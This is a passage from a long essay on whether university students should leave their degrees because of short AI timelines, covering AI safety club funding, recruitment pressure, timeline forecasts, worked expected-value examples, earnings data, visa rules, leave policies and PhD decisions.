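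By 2026 personal stipends had largely ended for undergraduates who run AI safety groups. Kairos took over the funding in July 2025 and offered stipends only to selected graduate students. According to Ogar (2026), *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, the 2026 call has the same arrangement. Neither announcement gives the amount of the graduate stipends. A student could still find another funder, but the figure of $80,000 for an undergraduate organiser no longer describes the main scheme.

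Some of the paid work has moved to professional staff. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years and is hiring a team to support groups. It also plans to fund regional organisers who would each serve several universities. Its generalist jobs pay $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The full-time job of these staff and organisers is to bring people into the field, and students can recognise that more easily than they can when a classmate has a grant to do it.

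People who received the old stipends describe different effects. Banerjee called his pay "outrageous" and said it didn't make him take the role more seriously. Another organiser at least doubled the time they spent on their club once they had funding, because they stopped feeling guilty about neglecting other things. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at college, and being paid to run her group let her concentrate on it. She turned the money down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it.

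Pay might also affect what organisers believe. One reader argued that an organiser who expects more funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general may slowly come to favour AI safety, because it is uncomfortable to argue for one thing and believe another. This is plausible and wouldn't require dishonesty, but nobody in the discussion had measured it. There is better evidence that pay affects how many hours organisers work, though it comes only from two people's recollections. If funding doubles an organiser's time, newcomers will get more invitations and more follow-up, whether or not the organiser's views have changed.

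### The organisers' side

Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford organiser, told the Washington Post that when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it difficult to believe. He was then mainly worried about animal welfare. He later joined Stanford's EA club, and by 2022 the progress of AI made the warnings seem prescient to him. The Anchorage Daily News version of the report describes him as patient in conversation and more measured than in his emails, in one of which he told students that failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". When the reporter said that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

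His plan for the Stanford group was less reassuring. He wanted to recruit widely and then "funnel" the most promising students towards AI safety work, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people thought the field sketchy and the group might damage its reputation. But professors who disagree are best placed to tell a 19-year-old what is wrong with an argument. Stanford had at least one who was willing to do so, Paul Edwards, who helped develop a course there on preventing human extinction. He took AI seriously enough to teach it and still thought climate change was the bigger threat.

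The case for encouragement doesn't depend on Mukobi's plan. Suppose a student asks what to do after graduation, and the adviser sincerely believes that AI could kill a large part of humanity within five years. If the adviser talks only about internships, the student will make plans without hearing something the adviser considers vital. If the adviser is right, the student could later reasonably ask why nobody had told them. Silence isn't neutral either, because parents, careers offices and bank recruiters will keep giving their own advice. Banerjee was drawn to the Columbia group partly because its members opposed what he called the university's "sellout culture".

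One reply to Banerjee went further and defended some pressure. Its author thought many people can live quite stably either by doing what everyone else does or by acting on ideas they find convincing. The author argued that people often need a push to move from the first to the second, and that those who move are often grateful and wish they had done it sooner. But the author was uneasy about the implications, and didn't "straightforwardly endorse" accepting bad reasoning because it produced good work.

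Gratitude is limited evidence because people inside the movement mostly meet those who stayed. People who regret the move tend to leave, as Banerjee did, and few publish their reasons. Those who gave up another career also have a strong motive to feel that the change was worth it.

An adviser can meet the duty to speak without any of this pressure by saying what they believe, how sure they are and which serious people disagree. The duty doesn't require them to fly a student to a retreat before the student has had time to read the other side, or to lose interest in students who choose global health. The adviser should also be more careful as the stakes rise for the student, who will bear nearly all the consequences if the forecast is wrong. A casual recommendation is fine for a weekend conference, which is easy to recover from. Advice to give up a degree should come with the adviser's forecast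 and the reasoning behind it, and the student is entitled to ask whether the adviser completed a degree.

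## The argument that short timelines make a degree too slow

A student can decide to leave without any recruiter's help, because the argument for it is easy to find online and sounds strong. Pieced together from what students and organisers have written, it has five premises:

1. AI will soon do most AI safety research.
2. The work people do before that happens counts the most.
3. Study uses up a large share of the years that are left.
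4. A student who leaves can contribute now.
5. No option that keeps the right to return does nearly as well.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. A student could be right that AI will take over research in three years and still gain nothing by leaving their degree, if nobody gives them research to do in the meantime.

### Will AI soon do most safety research?

An early 2025 guide for organisers said that human safety researchers will be "largely obsolete" once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely.

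The best new evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

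People are still in charge of that research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff use the models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger role. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his. METR gave little weight to employees' estimate that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because it came from informal polls and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

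Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and Infobae says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

METR was also studying how fast Anthropic makes its models more capable, not how fast it makes them safe. Anthropic's index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might overstate the improvement. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how large the difference can be ("SWE" is software engineering). It measures a task's length by how long a person would need, and compares the length at which AI succeeds half the time on different kinds of task. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, this length is now around 20 times what it is on METR's standard tasks. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, it is a half to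 a third of what it is on METR's. By these rough figures, the length for easily checked tasks is 40 to 60 times that for ordinary company work.

A lot of safety research is hard to check. If a model behaves well in a test, a researcher still has to work out whether it would behave well when nobody was testing it, and has no known correct answer to compare against. Safety research could therefore take longer to automate than programming. It could also need people for longer, because a company that doesn't trust its AI can't rely on that AI to certify itself.

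Someone with short timelines can reasonably reply that safety researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI already does well, so a beginner who would have done that work may be the first to become unnecessary. And if AI speeds up the building of powerful systems sooner than it speeds up safety work, people have less time to make those systems safe. The student would then have just as much reason to hurry, even though the premise would be wrong about who does the research.

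### Does early work count for more?

The usual argument is that safety work has diminishing returns. An extra year of work adds a lot if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, because few people will have had long to work on the problem, but it adds little if dangerous AI arrives in 2045, after thousands of people have had two decades. Researchers also know roughly what the AI systems of 2028 will look like, whereas those preparing for later systems could waste years on a kind that nobody ends up building.

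But a job can be urgent because it takes a long time, even if other jobs are due sooner. Someone who wants coffee in 15 minutes and fresh bread in an hour has to turn on the oven before making the coffee. Training good researchers may be similar. If everyone who could become one leaves to do whatever is useful this year, the field will be short of good researchers later.

The argument also treats a year of early work as equally valuable whoever does it. Even if work in 2027 counts double for being early, a first-year student's work that year may still be worth less than what they could do in 2030 with more training and much better AI tools.

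### How much of the remaining time does study take?

Nikola Jurković, the Harvard graduate who designed his own major to save time, wrote that each difficult course takes up whole percentage points of the productive time of someone with a short career. This is true of a five-year career, which is about 10,000 hours of full-time work, so a 200-hour course uses 2% of it. The same course uses 0.25% of a 40-year career. Three more years of a degree are 60% of a five-year career and 7.5% of a 40-year one.

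One reader replied that this depends on whether the field needs steady work or rare, outstanding work. If most progress comes from a few exceptional results, a talented person might do best to spend half of even a short career on obscure theory that could lead to one. Few students can know in advance that they are talented enough for this. The reader added that college teaches too little theory to prepare someone for such work.

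People in the field also disagree about how much training helps. The 2025 guide advised organisers to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an effect within two or three years. One reader of the guide objected that people with little experience had often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates might be a better choice over such a short period. If that objection is right, a student gives up less by leaving a degree.

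### A worked example

A simple calculation makes it easier to see which of these disagreements matter. *The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them.*

Let N be the number of years until AI takes over safety research, and d the years of study the student has left. One unit of output is what a new full-time researcher produces in a year. A student who leaves produces q units a year from the start, while a student who stays produces s units a year while studying and m units a year after graduating.

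If AI takes over before graduation, the student who stays never gets to use the degree, and leaving wins whenever q is larger than s. If N is greater than d, leaving wins when

qN > sd + m(N − d).

If the degree makes the graduate more productive (m is larger than q), staying eventually catches up. The break-even point is

N = d(m − s) / (m − q).

Suppose the student has three years left, does 0.3 of a researcher's work while enrolled and would be 30% more productive as a graduate. Then d = 3, s = 0.3, m = 1.3 and q = 1, and the break-even point is 10 years. This strongly favors leaving, since the student would need only to believe that AI will take over within a decade.

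However, the calculation assumes that the student gets a full-time role immediately. Suppose instead that they have a 50% chance of getting one, and otherwise keep producing 0.3 a year by studying and doing small projects alone. Their expected output is then 0.65 a year, and the break-even point falls to about 4.6 years. Changing the odds of getting a role this much affects the decision as much as a large change in the timeline forecast, yet students who post about leaving tend to write far more about the forecast.

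The result also depends on other assumptions. If experience teaches as much as the degree would have, the graduate's advantage disappears and they never catch up with a leaver who has a role. If work in the first three years counts double, the break-even point moves from 10 years to 17 when the leaver is certain to get a role, but only from 4.6 to 6.2 when the leaver has a 50% chance of getting one. The example also assumes that a leaver who doesn't find a role at first stays at 0.3 forever, which is harsh because many such people will find one later or go back to university.

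### Leaving only with an offer

The argument is weakest on the option of returning to university. The example so far compares staying with withdrawing, but students have other choices. They could take a year's leave to look for a role and return if they don't find one, or apply while enrolled and leave only if they get an offer. The table uses the same invented numbers and gives each plan a 50% chance of leading to a role.

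| Years until AI takes over | Stay and graduate | Withdraw, then look | Take a year's leave, return if there is no role | Apply while enrolled, leave only with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 23 | 13 | 21 | 21.5 |

Taking leave is always at least as good as withdrawing. If AI takes over within three years, the outcome is the same. If there is more time, taking leave is better, because a student whose job search fails loses a year rather than the degree. Applying for jobs before leaving school is at least as good as either option.

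Someone in favour of withdrawing could answer that a student with classes can't search properly, or can't start when an employer needs them. That may be true, but with five years to go, searching full time would have to raise the chance of a role from 50% to almost 80% for withdrawing to match applying before withdrawing. Even then, a student on leave would be just as free to search. The objection is stronger where a university refuses leave or limits it to a term, or where a student has already used up their leave.

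In the online discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student in the European Union expected AGI to do their "brain work" better and more cheaply by the time they graduated in 2027. The student was thinking of learning a trade and enjoying life for two or three years. Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI told the student not to drop out, and added that many universities let students take a break or change subject. This person did not regret leaving, but they already had a bachelor's degree and hadn't left to improve their own life.

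The student in that discussion was mainly worried about work and wellbeing, so the argument about safety research doesn't apply to them directly. Another reply applied it anyway by suggesting that anyone who believed such forecasts should work on making AI safe instead of going to college. The reply didn't address whether anyone would hire a first-year mathematics student to do that.

### What the forecasts predict

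All of this depends on N, and forecasters often mean different things when they give a date. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is the source of many of the forecasts that students quote. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. Its forecasts use several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
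- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The premise about safety research requires something close to the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date for the Automated Coder is too early to support that premise, because a company could have an Automated Coder and still need people to choose the experiments.

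The newest and most alarming forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

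Other forecasts are much later. On 4 September, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Metaculus's definition requires some skill with robots, which a safety researcher doesn't need. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, gave dates around mid-century. Its definition is also demanding, since the AI must outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

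| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as quoted to organisers | Early 2025 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by the end of 2027, 24% after 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
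| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | Median February 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Metaculus figure and the Institute's survey are older than METR's report, so some of those forecasters would probably give earlier dates now, but their estimates would have to change a lot to match the November forecast. Some people who take the danger seriously also doubt that forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

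The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition students can easily miss. A student choosing between leaving and staying needs a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and the head of Nvidia opposed it. A slowdown may never come, but a student who gives it any chance should expect somewhat later dates than those in the table.

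### From one date to a spread of dates

Students often plan around only the median date of a forecast, which can mislead them. The forecast quoted to organisers in early 2025 had a median of 2027 but gave a 24% chance to dates after 2035. A student with three years of study left who looked only at the median might have concluded that AI would take over before graduation.

The choice between leaving and staying is much closer when the worked example uses the whole forecast instead of only the median. This assumes that AI takes over in the middle of the year it arrives and that the student is certain to get a role. The dates up to 2035 favour leaving by an average of about 0.8 of a year's work, while the later dates favour staying. The two sides cancel out if the later dates average 21 years from the start of 2025, or about 2046. Anyone who expected them to average well beyond 2046 should have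 stayed, even if they gave even odds of AI taking over by 2027.

If a student who leaves has a 50% chance of a role, leaving and staying are almost equal for the dates up to 2035, and the later dates then favour staying by more than a year's work. Counting work in the first three years as double doesn't make leaving the better choice at those odds. If a role is certain, the double counting strengthens the case for leaving a lot, and leaving is better unless the late dates average more than 40 years away.

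More time before AI takes over leaves more room for gains and losses. In this example, a student who leaves can gain at most 2.1 years' work, and only if AI takes over exactly when they would have graduated. If it takes over after one year, they gain 0.7 years' work, and if it takes over after 20 years, they lose 3.

Extremely short timelines weaken the case for leaving a degree. Kairos estimates that even its most promising participants need some months to become useful. If AI took over a year after a student left this winter, and the student needed six months to get going, they would do half a year of work, compared with 0.3 of a year if they had stayed. Those extra few months might be very valuable, but the student would need a strong reason to think so.

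### Planning for the futures where the choice matters

One respondent in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* generalised this, advising the student to base the decision about university on the futures in which that choice matters more. If civilisation is likely to collapse within three years, the respondent reasoned, leaving university is understandable but won't achieve much.

A first-year student who published their own calculation also concluded that staying in school was better. The student estimated that rushing into alignment research would achieve 5 units of good if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while staying in school would achieve none if timelines were short and 50 if they were medium. If the two cases were equally likely, the expected value was 25 units for staying and 3.5 for leaving. Leaving was better only if the probability of short timelines was above 90%.

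The student admitted that the numbers were made up, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50. It means that finishing a degree makes someone 25 times as useful as rushing in would, which few people would believe about an undergraduate degree. In the worked example above, the graduate is only 15% ahead after 20 years. Staying can still be the better choice with a much smaller advantage than 25 times, but not for someone who is 90% confident in short timelines.

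The same advice can also support leaving a degree, and no choice of numbers can prevent this. People who stress diminishing returns think an extra researcher makes the most difference if timelines are short, because so few people will have worked on the problem by then, so they can follow the advice and conclude that they should leave. The two sides disagree about how many other people will be doing the work and how good a beginner's contribution would be, and neither side has measured this.

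A student can avoid part of the disagreement by choosing a plan that works reasonably well whether timelines are short or long. thezvi says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without incident. Leaving a degree only with an offer avoids both problems more easily than simply withdrawing. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, takes a harder line in *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* (2025). She thinks a plan that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to work at all.

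### Forecasts that move

The changes haven't all been small. Jurković's median for AGI fell from 20 years to three before rising to five. A student who followed only Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, would have had a similar experience:

| When Lifland gave it | His median for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2035 |

The group as a whole was also lengthening its timelines. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that Kokotajlo now expected the change "around 2030".

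AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, brought the forecasts forward again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half sooner than before. By November they thought it might well arrive before 2028. When a student began a three-year course in autumn 2025, the forecast would have left them time to graduate and work for years. In their second year, they would be hearing that they might not finish in time.

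The forecasters change their estimates when they get new evidence, and they publish the changes, so none of this proves that they are careless. Differences from earlier forecasts don't make the November one wrong. It will probably change too, and could move earlier or later, but a student can't dismiss it for that reason.

Changing forecasts make it riskier for a student to make a decision they can't undo. Lifland's median shifted by four years in seven months, so withdrawing in response to a forecast makes sense only if the student would still be glad of it after the forecast had shifted by several years. A leave of absence lets the student learn from the next two or three updates before deciding. If AI does take over in 2027, the student on leave will have lost nothing by keeping the right to return.

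People who recommend caution sometimes ignore the downside of waiting. A student who decides every six months to wait for the next forecast could easily still be waiting at graduation. Setting a date for the decision, as the student in Atlanta did, deals with this better than promising to act when the forecasts settle, since they may not settle until the AI has arrived.

### Who gains from urgency

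People who want students to join the field have a reason to tell them that time is short. Suspicion of this motive is much older than the present wave of departures. In 2019 an essay on an online forum argued that short timelines were spreading partly because they brought in money. One of its examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project later won €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. The essay also complained that nobody else could check some researchers' reasons for short timelines, which they kept secret on the grounds that publishing them would help somebody build AGI sooner.

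One reader replied that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and that a bias among technology companies was weak evidence about whether the forecast was true. The essayist denied having argued that the companies' bias proved the opposite forecast right. A second reader answered that nonprofits and universities also have a reason to exaggerate a danger, because people then come to them for advice. A third said the bias in AI research ran the other way, because researchers remembered earlier collapses in funding and thought long timelines made them look respectable. This reader could name four famous researchers who had publicly said that AGI was far away.

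Six years later, one participant admitted having been far too pessimistic about what AI would do in practice. This person wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that everyone else underrated it. It was reasonable to suspect their motives, but someone who relied on that suspicion to predict the next six years would have done badly.

The forecasters' recent record is also hard to explain as salesmanship. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, although earlier dates would have been better publicity for its scenario, *AI 2027*. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff didn't expect much acceleration before they studied Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic has more to gain because it is preparing to sell shares to the public.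 It also removed so much of the evidence that METR's judgement matters more than it should.

Students usually hear these forecasts from someone else, though, who chooses which ones to repeat. The 2025 guide named two forecasters to show organisers how quickly expectations were changing. Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Ajeya Cotra's had been 13 years in November 2023, but according to the guide she had since found progress on longer tasks almost twice as fast as she expected. The guide quoted nobody who thought AGI was several decades away, although it reminded organisers that timelines could be longer than they thought.

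The atmosphere has since become more urgent. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference of AI researchers, executives and activists in Berkeley, where Pariser sensed fear "bordering on panic" beneath the friendly conversation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said there that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". A student whose mentors attended that conference would probably hear about 2027 many times before hearing about 2050, even if all of them were sincere.

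## What a student gives up in degree, visa, graduate study and bargaining power

The worked example valued a degree only by how much research it would help someone do. A degree also affects a person's pay for decades, and for foreign students it can determine whether they may live in the United States. Someone who is certain that AI will take over within three years can ignore most of these effects, but anyone less certain needs to know which losses they could recover later.

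### Pay

Americans whose highest degree was a bachelor's earned a median of $1,578 a week in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*. Those with some college but no degree earned $1,062. The figures cover full-time workers aged 25 and over and exclude October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

| Highest qualification | Median per week, 2025 | Over 52 weeks |
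|---|---|---|
| High school | $966 | about $50,000 |
| Some college, no degree | $1,062 | about $55,000 |
| Bachelor's | $1,578 | about $82,000 |
| Master's | $1,876 | about $98,000 |
| Doctorate | $2,307 | about $120,000 |

Most of the extra earnings associated with college go to people who finish. Workers with some college but no degree earned only $96 a week more than those who stopped at high school, less than a sixth of the gap between high school and a bachelor's. A student who leaves after two of four years is therefore unlikely to get half the benefit.

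But these are averages for different groups of people, so they don't measure what one person would lose by leaving. Many people leave college because of money, illness or bad grades, any of which could also lower their later pay. A good programmer who got into MIT would probably earn well above $1,062 a week without a degree. One who went straight into a generalist job at Kairos would earn more than the typical graduate, starting in the first year. The missing degree would matter if that job ended or if the student never got it.

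A student who goes back to finish the degree can reverse much of this loss. Someone who graduates at 26 instead of 22 may miss a few years of graduate pay, but has the degree for the rest of their career. Going back is harder for someone who by then has rent to pay or a child to look after.

### Is AI making degrees worth less?

Some students suspect the degree they would give up is losing value anyway. The evidence so far suggests it has lost a little value in certain jobs.

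*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares American wages before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and law, each extra year of schooling went with roughly 7.5% more pay before the release and about 6.9% more after it. For three years of study, that is a drop from about 25% more pay to about 23%. In the least exposed occupations, such as truck driving, each extra year went with 1.7% more pay both before and after.

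Their explanation is that AI readily supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach, while judgement gained through practice is still scarce. For someone about three years out of education in an exposed occupation, the pay gain from another year of experience did rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, which slightly favours leaving for a job. However, the comparison is between people already doing the same kind of work, so it doesn't measure how much a degree helps someone get that work.

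Getting a first job has become harder in some occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to show that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but it fell to about 9 after they adjusted for how many graduates each occupation employs. They also found a similar pattern in jobs that don't require a degree, so students wouldn't avoid the problem by leaving college.

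Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in unemployment. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The group's unemployment rate hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted work but weren't actively looking for it.

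The job market for young graduates is still poor. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an unemployment rate of 5.2% for graduates aged 22 to 27 in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, but 42.5% of them had jobs that don't usually require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the weak market to low hiring across the economy and describes AI as an unlikely cause, partly because the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

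A student could fairly conclude from these figures that graduates are struggling. But the case for leaving also requires that people of the same age without degrees are catching up with graduates, and Fairlie and Wu found no significant sign of that in unemployment. All of this evidence is about the recent past, so it would be little help in forecasting a world where AI does most remote work.

### Time gained and courses missed

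People who left have published little about what they gained. Alice Blair and Adam Kaufman got safety jobs, and the person who quit a master's degree had no regrets, but none of them has publicly described in detail how the extra time helped.

Nikola Jurković has come closest, though he stayed at Harvard and only cut his coursework. He decided against courses including operating systems and a theory-heavy statistics class. He regrets his decision on advanced statistics but otherwise thinks his choices were close to the best available.

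Someone in AI safety might come to wish they knew more statistics. METR, for example, had to give a wide range for how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and deciding how wide to make such a range is a statistical problem. A student choosing courses at 19 may not yet know that they will end up doing this kind of work.

A missed course is the easiest of these losses to repair. A researcher can work through a textbook in the evenings, and *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, advises people to learn only enough machine learning to get into a research team, because the rest is easier to pick up there. But they have to study on top of a full-time job, without a teacher to notice what they have misunderstood. Jurković also had his degree by then. Someone who leaves in their first year misses dozens of courses, including some they don't yet know they need.

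### The right to stay in the country

Jurković finished the degree for immigration reasons. Most international undergraduates in the United States hold F-1 status, which requires full-time study. Under long-standing federal rules, a student who withdraws with the approval of the university's international office has 15 days to leave the country, and one who stops attending classes without that approval gets no grace period.

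Taking a leave of absence usually has the same effect. The university may hold the student's place, but the student normally can't stay in America during the leave and can't work there. A student who is away for more than five months generally needs new immigration papers to return, and may have to complete another full academic year to qualify for off-campus work training. A foreign student who took a year's leave to look for a safety job would have to search from abroad, whereas an American would lose only the year.

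Graduating gives a foreign student time to find an employer. F-1 graduates can normally apply for up to 12 months of work in their field, known as optional practical training, and those with degrees on a government list of science and technology subjects can apply for another 24 months. A student who withdraws halfway through doesn't get this post-graduation period.

After that, the usual route is the H-1B visa, for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. Three years of skilled work can replace each missing year of college, so someone who left two years early would need about six years of work, longer than a person with short AI timelines expects to have. The TN visa, for Canadians and Mexicans, also requires a degree in most of the professions it covers. The O-1 visa doesn't require a degree, but it is for people of "extraordinary ability" who can document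 wide recognition in their field, which few undergraduates could do.

Foreign students who stay enrolled but choose an easier major can also hurt their visa prospects. The extra 24 months of work depend on how the government classifies the degree, and the H-1B depends on whether the subject fits the job. A major that frees up ten hours a week for research could therefore shorten a student's time in the country by two years. An enrolled student may be able to do a research fellowship legally if the university treats it as part of the course, so it makes sense to ask the international office before accepting one. The office will also know about recent developments, such as the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 proposal to replace open-ended student stays with fixed terms.

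A student who loses F-1 status can apply again, but a consular officer can refuse, and no university can guarantee approval. This makes immigration status the hardest of these losses to reverse, so an American student and a foreign student with the same forecast about AI can reasonably make opposite decisions.

### Leave at Harvard and MIT

American students can test the decision to leave while giving up less. Harvard and MIT both let undergraduates in good standing take voluntary leave for non-medical reasons. At Harvard, a student on voluntary leave can normally return by telling the college well before the term starts. Blair had no plans to return to MIT when she spoke to Forbes, but whether she could return depends on how she left.

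The condition about good standing matters for students who are gradually withdrawing from their studies. Both universities can also require a student to leave, for example after repeated course failures. Harvard's handbook has long made it harder to return from required leave than from voluntary leave. The student has to petition, and the college ordinarily expects at least six months in a regular job first. If the student in Atlanta were at Harvard and failed courses by putting in 15% effort, they could lose the easier way back before deciding whether to go. Someone fairly sure they want a year away is better off taking leave while their grades are still good.

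Even voluntary leave has drawbacks. Borrowers usually have to start repaying federal student loans six months after they drop below half-time study, so a student who takes a full year off may owe payments before finding paid work. They may also lose campus housing and the student health plan. Jurković calls school "a great waiting room" because a student can keep learning and applying for jobs without a gap on their CV, and students on leave lose some of that advantage.

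Before taking leave, a student should get written confirmation of the return deadline, any limit on the length of leave, and the effect on financial aid. At MIT, the student support office is the place to start. A withdrawal form can look much like a leave form, and a student who is tired and frightened about AI could easily sign the wrong one.

### Whether to do a PhD

Students who finish their first degree face the same choice again a year or two later, and people in the field disagree more openly about it at that stage. According to the 2022 guide, the main disagreement is about how well a PhD teaches "research taste", which it defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. The second is about timelines. In the guide's view, a PhD looks bad if AGI is five years away, but much less so if it is 15.

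The guide divides researchers into leads, who choose and run projects, and contributors, who carry them out. Most leads had PhDs. In 2022, DeepMind explicitly required one for its research scientists but not for its research engineers. The author could name ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding, but thought it plausible that several of them would do much better work in five years if they got a PhD first.

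That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the PhD made them good, because doctoral programmes choose people who already do research well. According to the guide, an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme needed roughly one first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference to have a decent chance. Many people who meet that standard might have become leads without one. The guide lists mentorship from a great researcher and a good place to practise as most important, and adds that people sometimes find both in industry. A student with a job offer and a PhD offer would learn more by asking who would supervise them in each than by arguing about PhDs in general.

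Progress in AI since 2022 affects both sides of this argument. If AI takes over running experiments first, research taste becomes more valuable. But a student who starts a six-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2033, and AI may have some research taste by then.

Some careers require a degree, regardless of its value as training. Professors need a PhD, and only professors can supervise doctoral students. In the American civil service, a doctorate alone can qualify someone for many professional jobs at grade GS-11, while a bachelor's alone usually qualifies them at GS-5. Credentials also matter to people outside the field. Transformer argues that safety researchers gave up academia's "inherited legitimacy" when they built their own institutions, and that their expertise won't matter unless they can win the trust of people beyond their circle. A legislator who doesn't know what MATS is may be more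 willing to listen to a researcher with a doctorate.

The main objection to graduate study, apart from time, is limited access to the most advanced models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university can match. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best systems. They are partly mistaken, because some company employees reported having little more access than academics do. University researchers are also freer to choose a topic and publish on it.

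According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Across the whole economy, people with doctorates earn about $38,000 a year more than those with only a bachelor's, but only after years on a stipend.

The guide also warns that a PhD can make people miserable. It suggests that someone who copes badly with unstructured work and weak feedback should probably not do one, and that anyone with depression or anxiety should choose a supportive adviser very carefully. Hearing a gloomy forecast as well is unlikely to help these students.

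Skipping a PhD is easier to undo than skipping a first degree. According to the guide, people can apply after working as research engineers, though they will need papers and references, which not every job provides. Starting a PhD is also fairly easy to undo, since many American programmes award a master's to students who leave partway. Someone who withdraws as an undergraduate also gives up graduate school, at least until they go back, because most American PhD programmes require a bachelor's degree or its equivalent.

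### Leverage

The machine learning specialist who asked the Stanford student whether they were sure about dropping out also said the degree would give them more prestige, more ability to choose their own future, and more "leverage".

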